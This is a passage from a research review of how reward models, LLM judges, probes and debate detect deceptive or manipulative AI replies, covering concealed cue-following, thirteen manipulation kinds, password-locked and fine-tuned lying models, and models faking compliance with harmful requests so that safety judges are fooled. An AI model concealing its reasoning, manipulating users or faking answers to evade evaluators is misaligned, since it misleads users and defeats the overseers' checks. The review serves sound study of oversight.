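| DeepSeek | GPT-4o's rating | 74 ± 17 | no pairs | 78 ± 29 | 80 ± 39 |
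| DeepSeek | Shorter length | 71 ± 22 | no pairs | 67 ± 33 | 75 ± 49 |

The concealing reply is ahead in every cell, though some of the error margins include 50%. The GPT-4o figures are also inconsistent. Every result by cue is higher than the overall result for the same model. Gemini's lowest is 65% against 63% overall, and Qwen's lowest is 84% against 71%. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so the overall figures must cover other pairs or count them differently. Chua and Evans do not explain the difference. Both sets of figures show a preference for the concealing reply, but the size of that preference is uncertain.

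GPT-4o could not detect that a concealing reply was unfaithful, because it scored one reply at a time and the same text would be an honest explanation from a model that had believed its answer all along. An admission is visible in the text, though, and can look bad to a rater for several reasons. Chua and Evans suggest that a rater may mistake a true admission for something the model made up, or prefer a simple explanation to visible doubt and backtracking. In the honest reply about the temple mounds, the model also admits to giving up its own best judgment, a real fault in the reasoning that the concealing reply shares but hides.

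A reply that admits to bias can also violate the user's instructions. The argument and wrong-example prompts include an instruction not to let the cue bias the answer, and GPT-4o was told to grade instruction following. But this cannot fully explain why the concealing reply won, because it still won at least 74% of the time with the professor and black-square prompts, which contain no such instruction.

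Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the shorter reply always won, the concealing reply would win 69% of the time for Gemini, 82% for Qwen and 73% for DeepSeek across all cues. For Gemini and Qwen, these rates are higher than those under GPT-4o's ratings. If GPT-4o tends to favour shorter replies, length could account for much of its preference for concealing replies, but if it tends to favour longer ones, its penalty for admissions may be even larger than the figures suggest. Separating the effects of length and admission would require pairs of equal length.

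The experiment also used GPT-4o, an LLM judge with a one-line instruction, instead of a reward model. A reward model trained on people's choices might treat admissions differently. The pairs come only from questions on which a model admitted using the cue in some replies but not others. A few of the concealing replies may be honest, since answers occasionally switch without any cue.

### Factual accuracy

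Developers routinely test whether reward models score accurate answers above inaccurate ones. These tests do not establish whether the inaccurate answers were knowingly false, so they are mainly evidence about how reward models score mistakes.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test of reward models, has a section on factual accuracy. Each prompt comes with four answers, and the reward model should score the most accurate one highest. Some of the false answers are ordinary errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle factual mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the answers by accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the resulting sets. *RewardBench 2* leaves out the sets on which the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total.

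The test was hardest for reward models when all the false answers were ordinary errors, and the creators conclude that reward models are good at spotting errors that a model was instructed to make. Instructed errors are closer to deception than ordinary ones, because the model may well know the fact it is changing. Sharma and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues also used instructed errors, so their experiments may overstate how well raters detect a model's spontaneous falsehoods. The effect may be small, however, because the creators found no clear overall difference in difficulty between the ways of mixing the two kinds of error.

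Answers from different models also vary in style and layout. *RM-Bench* (2024) reduces this problem by starting with an accurate answer from GPT-4o and having a model insert factual errors into it. After people checked both versions, 183 pairs of chat answers remained. Because one answer is an edited copy of the other, a difference in score should depend more on the error and less on the writing. Researchers could adapt this design to deception by putting the relevant facts in the prompt.

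A reward model may also represent the accuracy of an answer without using it in the score. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, looked for this information in released reward models. They kept each model fixed and used existing labels to train a small classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier's input was the model's internal state at the end of an answer, which the model also uses to compute the score.

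A classifier that used the reward models' internal states to predict whether answers were correct was about 65% to 75% accurate, depending on the model. Its accuracy was 68.7% and 69.8% for two reward models based on LLaMA 3, compared with 61.8% for the LLaMA 3 chat model. When the classifier had to sort answers into three classes (incorrect, partly correct and correct), its accuracy for four of the larger models was between 44% and 52%. The internal states therefore contain some information about correctness, but not enough for this kind of classifier to sort answers reliably. The test used separate answers rather than matched pairs, and it did not measure how much this information affects the final score.

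### Agreement, confidence, fluency and admissions

When a rater cannot check a claim, a deceptive answer could score as high as an honest one, or higher, because it agrees with the user, sounds confident, reads fluently or admits no fault. Most of the experiments change several of these features at once.

Agreement is the explanation with the most evidence, but in the pairs that Shapira and colleagues used, the agreeing answer is also the false one. A cleaner test would keep both answers fixed and change only the user's stated belief. If the false answer's score rose whenever the user believed it, agreement would be the cause. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) isolates agreement by using a fixed phrase. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers in a training set (40% in one example), trained reward models on that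 set, and then added the phrase to the worse answer in each test pair. Only the phrase changes, so the test measures its effect directly. But the researchers created the association through training, so the test does not show whether released reward models have it.

The experiment by Tripathi and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of confident wording. Assertive rewrites swayed LLM judges, but the experiment did not use reward models. Sharma and colleagues found that an authoritative tone sometimes predicted people's choices in the HH-RLHF data better than agreement did. This is a correlation, and confident answers may also be right more often. Neither result concerns answers that a model knew to be false.

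None of these studies changes fluency alone. Sharma and colleagues come closest, with two equally true corrections that score very differently when compared with the same falsehood. But the detailed correction is longer, better argued and written by a model rather than a person, and any of these differences could explain its higher score. Chua and Evans separate the effect of an admission from that of the final answer, but not from the effects of length or visible hesitation.

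The studies of released reward models also leave out replies that are true but misleading, like the one about the serviced boiler. Shapira and colleagues tested false statements that agree with the user, and the accuracy benchmarks test factual errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues score other kinds of deceptive replies, but with reward models they trained themselves on simulated labels.

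## Experiments in which a judge rules on honesty, harm or correctness

In other experiments, researchers ask an LLM judge directly whether an answer is manipulative, false, harmful or correct, because a general quality score does not show whether the rater noticed a deception.

Many of these experiments report an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher for dishonesty than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

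### Giving the judge an honest alternative

A judge that scores one reply at a time cannot compare it with a more honest one. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) address this with a method called Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives (JUSSA). It makes the model under test write a second, more honest reply to the same question, and the judge reads both.

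The second reply comes from steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers find the vector and use it as follows:

1. They take one question and put it to the model in two forms. The base prompt asks it plainly, and the provoking prompt adds an instruction or remark that invites dishonesty.
2. They record the model's reply to the base prompt, which serves as the honest example.
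3. They search for the vector that makes the model most likely to write this honest reply when it is given the provoking prompt. In mathematical terms, they minimise −Σ log P(next word of the honest reply), where each probability depends on the earlier words, the provoking prompt and the vector.
4. They add the same vector while the model answers all the other questions.
5. They show the judge each original reply next to its steered version. The judge scores both on a scale from 0 to 10, and only the original reply's score counts.

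Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, wrote the replies. The judges were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and full) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They saw only the base prompt, so they had to detect any dishonesty from the reply itself. Eshuijs and colleagues also ran ordinary single scoring and side-by-side scoring of the honest and provoked replies. They treat side-by-side scoring as an ideal case because nobody has the honest reply for comparison outside an experiment.

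In one test, Gemma reviewed each of 300 short poems twice, once when asked to answer objectively and once after the user said, "I really like this poem." According to an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4.1 nano rated the second review as more sycophantic in 88.7% of pairs when it compared the two side by side. When it scored each review separately, it rated the second as more sycophantic in 42.3% of pairs and gave both the same score in 57.0%. With the steered alternative, the second review was rated more sycophantic in 76.7% of pairs.

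Nano therefore ranked the flattering review as less sycophantic in fewer than 1% of pairs under single scoring. Its scores were mostly too coarse to separate the two reviews, and the alternative helped it distinguish them. The change looks smaller in AUC, which rose from 0.709 to 0.848, because AUC gives half credit for ties.

These reviews are at most mildly deceptive, because whether a poem is good is a matter of taste. The judge can also recognise flattery without knowing any hidden fact. Reviews written after the user's remark contained "poem is" about twice as often as the objective reviews did, as in "This poem is beautifully written". The objective reviews tended to describe the poem, as in "This poem uses evocative imagery".

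### Thirteen kinds of manipulation

The paper's second dataset is closer to deception about facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 40 user questions for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, and Gemma answered each one with and without an instruction to manipulate the user. Some instructions call for false information, some for slanted presentation without false statements, and some for emotional pressure. The table shows how often two judges, comparing the replies side by side, gave the manipulative reply the higher manipulation score.

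| Kind of manipulation | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial time pressure | 57.5% | 100% |
| Assistant self-interest | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Cherry-picked evidence | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Emotional manipulation | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| False causality | 80.0% | 52.5% |
| False credentials | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| False dichotomy | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| False transparency | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Hidden premises | 97.5% | 87.5% |
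| Manufactured consensus | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Manufactured scarcity | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Risk distortion | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| Strategic omission | 82.5% | 100% |

The judges' results are weak for three kinds of manipulation. For false credentials, the model hints at expertise through technical terms and vague references to research, without claiming a qualification. Nano rated the honest reply as more manipulative in a quarter of these pairs. For false causality, the model presents a correlation as a cause, and Haiku's verdicts were close to chance. For false dichotomy, the model discusses two options as though no others existed. Nano scored 60% of these pairs as ties, but the judges may not be at fault, because Gemma often discussed only two options in its honest replies too.

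The later version of the paper drops four kinds of manipulation from its main results: false dichotomy, false causality, false transparency and risk distortion. It does so because the honest replies sometimes already contained the manipulation, and some of the manipulative replies were too subtle to detect. Human annotators also had trouble with these four kinds. Removing pairs in which both replies are manipulative makes the test cleaner, but leaving out subtle manipulation makes it easier, and the method is meant to catch subtle manipulation. The results for the nine remaining kinds should therefore be read as results for fairly visible manipulation.

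Replies that use strategic omission or cherry-picked evidence can mislead without containing a false statement, like the reply about the serviced boiler. Both judges caught most of them. But the questions concern public topics, such as whether juice cleanses work or whether mining a cryptocurrency is profitable, so a judge can supply the missing drawbacks from its own knowledge. It also saw a fuller reply next to the slanted one. A judge could not learn from either of these that a particular boiler broke down twice last winter.

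### When the alternative helps and when it hurts

For the nine remaining kinds, the steered alternative raised the average AUC from 0.893 to 0.946 for the full GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Haiku. One question is whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The manipulative reply cites a survey in which 92% of experts supposedly agree that it is crucial. Without a steered alternative for comparison, Nano gave this reply a manipulation score of only 2 out of 10 and the honest reply a 1. Next to a steered reply stating that no single factor guarantees success, the manipulative reply scored 7 and the honest one 2.

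Over the whole set, however, nano's AUC fell from 0.813 to 0.730 with the alternative. The pattern reversed on the poems, where nano improved and the full GPT-4.1 fell from 0.957 to 0.907. To find the source of the gains, Eshuijs and colleagues split the pairs by whether single scoring had already ranked them correctly.

| Task | Judge | Ranked correctly by single scoring | AUC on the other pairs, without → with alternative | AUC on correctly ranked pairs, without → with alternative |
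|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | GPT-4.1 nano | 64% | 0.492 → 0.630 | 0.980 → 0.785 |
| Manipulation | GPT-4.1 mini | 69% | 0.450 → 0.773 | 0.947 → 0.959 |
| Manipulation | GPT-4.1 full | 82% | 0.485 → 0.815 | 0.930 → 0.945 |
| Manipulation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 0.440 → 0.808 | 0.949 → 0.962 |
| Poems | GPT-4.1 nano | 42% | 0.491 → 0.818 | 0.952 → 0.890 |
| Poems | GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 0.490 → 0.669 | 0.977 → 0.888 |
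| Poems | GPT-4.1 full | 95% | 0.500 → 0.594 | 0.974 → 0.919 |
| Poems | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88% | 0.446 → 0.665 | 0.971 → 0.938 |

The researchers conclude that an alternative helps a judge that is capable enough to use it and still has mistakes to correct. But splitting the pairs by whether the judge first ranked them correctly exaggerates the contrast. If the judge's scores contain some random error, any second attempt will tend to improve results on the pairs it got wrong and worsen them on the pairs it got right. The manipulation results for mini, full GPT-4.1 and Haiku are more convincing because these judges improved slightly even on pairs they had already ranked correctly.

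The judges might also have marked down the manipulative replies partly for lacking a disclaimer, since up to a quarter of the steered replies contained a statement such as "I am an AI" and none of the manipulative ones did. The vector came from a single false-credentials example, and false credentials was among the kinds of manipulation with the largest gains, so the vector could be narrowly fitted to that example. This is less likely because vectors trained on other kinds had similar effects. All the replies came from one small model instructed to manipulate, so a larger model that misleads without being told to may be harder to catch.

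### Judging models that are known to lie

Evidence that a model knew the truth allows a stricter test. Wang and colleagues built five settings in which Claude models give false answers, including the harm-related questions and the password-protected mathematics described earlier. They asked a judge to rate from 1 to 100 whether the assistant had made any factually inaccurate statement. In three settings, they turned on the lying model's step-by-step reasoning and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge the replies both with and without it. The other two settings did not allow this comparison.

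| Setting | What the model lies about | Why it lies | AUC, reply only | AUC, reply and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts that it knows or that the prompt supplies | A role in the prompt rewards lying | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Secret side constraint | An encrypted instruction that it can follow | Fine-tuning to deny it | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Password lock | Solutions to mathematics problems | Fine-tuning to answer badly without a password | 0.64 | 0.66 |
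| Harm pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user seems to intend harm | – | – |
| Hidden goal | Its own aims | Fine-tuning to conceal them | – | – |

In the MASK example, the model plays a campaign worker, and a voter asks whether the candidate kept a promise about student debt. Anyone with general knowledge can check the answer, and the researchers included the setting because they expected it to be easy. In the secret side constraint setting, the user's message contains a line of scrambled text. The model can decode and obey the line, but when asked what it says, the model claims to know of no such instruction. A reader without the cipher could not check this denial. The AUC of 0.80 does not show that the judge decoded the text, since a flat denial next to an obviously coded message may look suspicious in itself.

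Password lock gave the lowest of the three figures, 0.64, even though a judge can in principle check mathematics. Without its password, the fine-tuned model imitates a weaker model, so its false solutions resemble honest mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had the password-locked model assess its own quoted solutions, the AUC was 0.87. That test used a different judge and replies written without the extended reasoning, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.64 can't be attributed to either change alone.

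Across all five settings, models that assessed their own quoted replies reached an average AUC of 0.82, even though three of the models had been trained to lie. Models trained to state a falsehood in one context did not reliably defend it in another. The researchers warn that they made little effort to produce a model that lies consistently, and that such a model might do far worse as its own judge. Further training on examples of honesty, combined with a prompt that encouraged honesty, raised the average to 0.88.

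Changes to the wording of the request had smaller effects. Quoting the conversation back to the model worked better than asking it in the next turn whether it had just said anything inaccurate. Telling the judge that the assistant was another copy of itself, and so had the same knowledge, did not help.

The way Wang and colleagues produced their labels is the strongest sign that facts matter. For the secret side constraint, they gave a Claude judge the decoded instruction, told it that the model knew the contents, and treated its verdict as the truth. An AUC of 0.80 therefore measures how well a judge without the decoded text reproduces the verdicts of a judge that has it. They did not test whether the informed judge is accurate, and they say that they were not always confident in their labels.

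### Liars' Bench and lies that the text does not reveal

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection, Liars' Bench, which contains lies and honest replies from four open-weight models in seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detectors, reuses four of these settings. In one, the user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to be honest or to deceive. In another, the model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. This model was fine-tuned to answer wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a man's first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting.

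A judge that can read the whole exchange has different evidence in these two settings. When the system prompt contains an order to deceive, the judge can see it before checking any fact. With the triggered reply, the judge sees no such order but can check the answer against the passage. It could find that the answer is wrong without learning that the model was lying, because a single exchange doesn't show that the man's name mattered. To find that out, the judge would need to see the same question with a different opening.

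Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that existing detectors systematically fail on some of the lies in Liars' Bench, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the model that conceals its own aims. Scores there were much lower than in the other settings, and the researchers could not be sure how well the model knew its own aims.

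Goyal and colleagues used the Liars' Bench data to measure how much extra access to a model helps in detecting its lies. They trained small neural networks to classify replies as lies or honest answers, first from the text alone, then with the probabilities the model gave to its words, and then with its internal activations, one layer at a time. The first layer of activations improved detection the most, and further layers added little. More training examples and larger classifiers helped modestly. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, larger classifiers still helped, but more access did not always help. These classifiers learned from labelled lies, so their results do not show how often a judge with only a written instruction would detect a lie.

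### Faked answers to harmful requests

Safety testers send harmful requests to a model and use LLM judges to count how often it gives real help. A model can distort this count by pretending to comply while giving a deliberately wrong, useless answer. A judge that detects the pretence should give the fake answer a lower harm score than a genuine one.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, helping and faking. Many chose to fake, but the rate varied widely, even among models from the same developer. Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often faked, while Grok-3 did not. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never faked. The researchers found no reliable link between faking and general capability. In the nine models for which they had both measures, they also found no link between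 faking and the tendency to lie in the MASK tests.

They then instructed the models to produce fakes, to measure how convincing the fakes could be. They removed refusals and scored the rest with eight widely used judges of harmful output. The table gives the average score for five of the models, where 1 means the judge rated every fake as fully harmful.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2 | GPT-4.1 mini | Nemotron Nano 4B |
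|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.955 | 0.199 |
| HarmScore | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.869 | 0.986 | 0.221 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| HarmBench | 0.996 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| WildGuard | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.134 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.967 | 0.894 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.711 |
| JailJudge | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.124 |
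| LlamaGuard | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.425 | 0.166 |

Fakes by Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2 fooled all eight judges most of the time. Kimi-K2's fakes had the highest average score, although it almost never faked when it had the choice. Fakes by weaker models generally scored lower. GPT-5 is an exception among strong models, with an average of only 0.153, but its StrongReject scores varied so much between repeats that this average is weak evidence of its skill.

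A judge that checks only whether an answer complies with a harmful request may be right to count a convincing fake, since the fake appears to comply. This reasoning doesn't apply to StrongReject and HarmScore, which were designed to take the quality of an answer into account as well as compliance. StrongReject still scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes at 0.975, even though it ran on GPT-5-mini, a capable model when the study appeared.

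LlamaGuard gave the fake answers lower scores than the other judges did, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to its known tendency to miss harmful answers in general. That tendency would lower its scores for genuine answers too, so the low scores are not evidence that it detected the fakes.

The table contains no genuine answers by the same models, so it doesn't show the actual difference in score between genuine and fake answers, but it does limit how much higher the genuine ones could score. JailbreakBench gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes 0.999 out of a maximum of 1, so genuine answers could score at most 0.001 higher. With HarmScore, they could score up to 0.195 higher.

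### Checking that the fakes were deliberate

A model may give a useless answer by mistake, or include something accurate in an answer it meant to be useless. To establish intent, Panfilov and colleagues trained probes, a simple kind of lie detector, on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, a model states the same true fact, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Because the fact is the same, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changes the model's internal state.

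The researchers tested the probes on arithmetic, where anyone can check the answers. Each school problem had a harmless version and a version reworded around a harmful theme. For each model, they kept the problems it solved correctly in the harmless version. They then gave it the reworded versions and instructed it to answer harmful questions incorrectly on purpose. A wrong answer was probably deliberate, because the model had already solved the same calculation.

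QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, gave 85 such wrong answers and answered another 85 problems correctly despite the instruction. The probe missed about 1% of the wrong answers and flagged about 8% of the correct ones. Both groups had the harmful theme and the same instruction, so neither the theme nor the instruction can explain how the probe told them apart. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers chose its layer by its performance on these same problems. The probes did badly on the smallest models, but two of these models gave only four wrong answers each, too few for a meaningful test.

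For each of three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the faked answers to harmful requests and under 5% of the answers to ordinary requests. This supports the claim that the models were trying to deceive. It is weaker evidence that every faked answer was useless, because a probe reads the model's internal state and does not check the answer's content. Panfilov and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at falsifying them. If some of the faked answers contained real information, the judges were partly right about those.

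### Reading the reasoning instead of the activations

Panfilov and colleagues also had two LLM judges, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, read each model's written reasoning and answer on the arithmetic problems and decide whether the model was trying to deceive. The table compares the judges with the probes by F1, which is high only if a detector flags most deceptive answers and few others.

| Model that answered | Activation probe | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 |
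|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 84.2 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| Average of eight models | 49.2 | 43.5 | 47.0 |

GPT-5 did about as well as the probes. It did equally well when it saw only the reasoning, so it had little need to check the arithmetic. The researchers think the models' reasoning often stated the plan to deceive. Judges that see only the answers to harmful requests lack this evidence, which may largely explain why the fakes succeed.

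In Wang and colleagues' experiments, showing the judge the reasoning raised the AUC by only about 0.02 on average. This result is compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' if the models differed in how openly they reasoned about lying. Panfilov and colleagues' models had just read an instruction to deceive and had reason to discuss it. The password-locked model had learned to give poor solutions, and its reasoning may contain only a poor solution. In the MASK setting, the judge's AUC was already 0.95 without the reasoning, which left little room for improvement.

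Results for activation probes are also mixed. In earlier work, a probe on a Llama model reached an AUC of 0.964. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with similar settings and got 0.696. They had more success with a narrower signal, an internal feature of Haiku that tracks the correct multiple-choice answer, which detected every lie in the harm pressure setting.

Probes can also react to a plan that the model never carries out. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to deceive on the reworded arithmetic problems. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it would introduce an error but then gave the correct answer. The probe flagged these answers as deceptive. A judge that read the reasoning could make the same mistake unless it checked the arithmetic.

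### One adviser or two opposed debaters

Eshuijs and colleagues asked their judges to rate how correct each reply was, as well as how manipulative. When Haiku scored replies singly, the honest ones averaged 7.99 out of 10 for correctness and the manipulative ones 6.83, a gap of 1.16 points. The gap grew to 1.64 with the steered alternative and to 1.92 side by side. For nano, the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.68 with the alternative. Even under the best of these conditions, the manipulative replies still scored well above the middle of the correctness scale.

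Debate lets each side answer the other, which these comparisons do not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong option. In the version with a single adviser, called consultancy, a model that has read the story argues for the option the experimenters assign. An adviser assigned the wrong option must mislead the judge despite having the text that shows that option is wrong, so it meets the definition of deception.

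If the adviser is assigned the wrong option half the time, a judge that always accepts its argument will be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. To do better, the judge must notice when the argument is weak. It can ask the adviser questions, but the adviser is still arguing for its assigned option when it replies.

In a debate, a second model argues for the other option and can point out what the first leaves out. Khan and colleagues also let the debaters quote the story and marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge had a few facts it could accept without trusting either debater. LLM judges were 76% accurate after debates and 48% accurate without help, while human judges were 88% and 60% accurate. Debate also gave better results than a single adviser.

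*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from one model assigned a random answer to defend. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone on reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted a wrong answer less often after a debate than after advice from one model.

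These results depend on one side always defending the truth, as happens in the assigned debates. If two copies of a model shared a mistake, or both had a reason to hide the same fact, neither would defend the truth on that point. A single adviser may also do less damage in practice than in the experiment, where it is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

### A contrast, the facts or a stronger judge

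The poem reviews allow a rough comparison between giving the judge a steered, contrasting reply and using a stronger judge. GPT-4.1 nano ranked 42% of the pairs correctly without the contrasting reply and 77% with it, while the full GPT-4.1 ranked 95% correctly without it. When the evidence is visible in the wording, a stronger judge can help more than a contrasting reply, and the contrasting reply distracted the best judges. On the nine kinds of manipulation, the full model still misranked or tied 18% of pairs when it scored replies one at a time, and the contrasting reply helped it.

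A judge's capability matters less when the judge can't see the evidence. GPT-5-mini could not separate competent fakes from harmful answers by reading them, while GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model, reached an F1 of 84 on QwQ-32B's arithmetic once it could read the reasoning. This comparison is only suggestive, because arithmetic is easier to judge than specialist instructions. The reading questions isolate the effect better. Judges without help scored at chance on them, and their accuracy rose when debaters showed them parts of the story.

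A contrasting answer can also supply facts, so it is hard to tell whether the contrast or the facts helped the judge. For example, the steered reply about the growth mindset gave nano both a more honest tone to compare with and the statement that no single factor guarantees success. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group of judges a list of the relevant facts and another group an honest reply that adds no information. Testing weak and strong judges in both groups would show how far a judge's ability can replace either kind of help.

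## Checks of deception judges against people and against one another

Many of the experiments described so far rely on an LLM judge to decide which replies are deceptive. If the judge mislabels replies, the honest and deceptive groups get mixed, which usually shrinks the measured score gap between them. Mislabeling also distorts counts of how often models deceive. In five studies from 2026, researchers therefore asked people to label a sample of the same replies and compared their labels with the judge's.

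### Five judges and their human checks

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, studied how confident models claim to be when they deceive. They collected replies from open-weight models, with and without an instruction to answer falsely, and had GPT-5-Nano flag the deceptive ones. They told the judge to identify who would be misled, what false belief the reply would create and what evidence points to deliberate deception, and not to flag a reply if the evidence is unclear.

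*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents. In a typical case, the company owes a customer a refund but would rather keep the money. The judge, GPT-5.1, looks for false claims by the agent and must quote them. A claim counts as a lie only if a program finds the quotation in the agent's messages.

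*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models for deception in software engineering. In some cases, the user demands something impossible, and a reply counts as deceptive if the model recognises the problem but presents the demand as achievable. In others, the user asks for help deceiving someone else, for example with a report that a failed deployment succeeded. A model that helps counts as deceptive even if it adds a warning.

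*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks from 28 professional fields. Each task has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflicting goal. Luikham checked the judge that rated deception in Llama's replies.

| Study | Judge | Human sample | Agreement with people | What the judge saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano | Student volunteers; majority label, unclear replies excluded | Deceptive replies: precision 0.944, recall 0.889 | Question, reference answer, reasoning and final answer |
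| KnownLieBench | GPT-5.1 | 60 items; consensus of two people | 92.8%, kappa 0.815 | Full dialogue and the facts of the case |
| Liu and colleagues | Kimi-K2.6 | 100 replies; two researchers, with a third to settle disagreements | 94% | Request and answer, plus the reasoning for impossible demands |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 100 instances; 20 volunteers, five per instance | 97% | Task information and the agent's outputs and actions |
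| Luikham | GPT-4.1 Mini | 120 replies; one person | 85% for fabrication, 82% for omission | Facts, question and reply |

All five judges had the relevant facts or the user's full request, so their results do not apply to a judge that sees only a question and a plausible reply, such as the rater of the letting agency's assistant.

### Reading the agreement figures

People agreed with 94.4% of GPT-5-Nano's "deceptive" labels (its precision), and it flagged 88.9% of the replies that people called deceptive (its recall). Its "non-deceptive" labels were less reliable, as people considered about 21% of those replies deceptive. It also flagged about 11% of the replies that people considered non-deceptive.

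Precision depends on how common deception is. Judging by the published figures, people called about two thirds of this sample deceptive. If only 100 of 1,000 replies were deceptive and GPT-5-Nano made errors at the same rates, it would flag 89 of those and 103 honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Its error rates may well differ on other replies. It flagged 8% of the replies that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave to MASK prompts without extra instructions, so it probably flagged honest replies less often there than in the human check.

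Raw agreement has a similar weakness. According to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in only 1.6% of the neutral coding tasks that Xu and colleagues set. A judge that called every one of those runs honest would agree with Claude Fable 5 on 98.4% of them without detecting anything. How impressive 97% agreement is therefore depends on the mix of honest and deceptive behaviour in the 100 instances. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

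kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. Luikham's judge had a kappa of about 0.73 on unsteered and moderately steered replies, but 0.39 on the most strongly steered ones, which were often incoherent and hard for anyone to rate.

The samples are also small. KnownLieBench tested five candidate judges on two sets of 30 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a kappa of 0.64 on the first set and 1.00 on the second. All five judges did better on the second set, so it was probably easier.

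Liu and colleagues chose Kimi-K2.6 as the judge because it agreed with people on 94 of 100 replies, compared with 89 for the runner-up. They used the same 100 replies to choose the judge and to report its agreement with people, so 94% may be slightly too high. Their two researchers agreed with each other on 91 replies before the third stepped in. Kimi-K2.6 is also one of the seven models tested, but it did not obviously favour its own replies. It labelled 80% of its replies to impossible demands deceptive, and 99% of its replies to requests for help with deception.

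A judge validated with one set of instructions may not be reliable with another. A 2026 experiment found that judges are more lenient when told that low scores have consequences for the judged model.

### Four judges on the same replies

Asad and colleagues also compared GPT-5-Nano with three other judges. They selected 600 replies, half of which GPT-5-Nano had flagged, and gave every judge identical instructions. GPT-5-Nano agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 81.7% of the replies, with GPT-5.6 Luna on 80.2% and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 69.5%. Chance agreement is 50% because GPT-5-Nano had flagged half the replies, so kappa is 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 5 [(0.817 − 0.5) / 0.5], 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers call the two strongest of the other judges, agreed with each other at 0.80.

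Much of the disagreement with Gemini is over how much evidence is needed to flag a reply. Going by the published figures, Gemini flagged about 25% of the 600 replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 45%, Claude Sonnet 5 47% and GPT-5-Nano 50%. Asad and colleagues therefore describe their deception rates as upper bounds relative to stricter judges. The bound applies to the totals, not to each reply, since Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 45 replies that GPT-5-Nano had passed.

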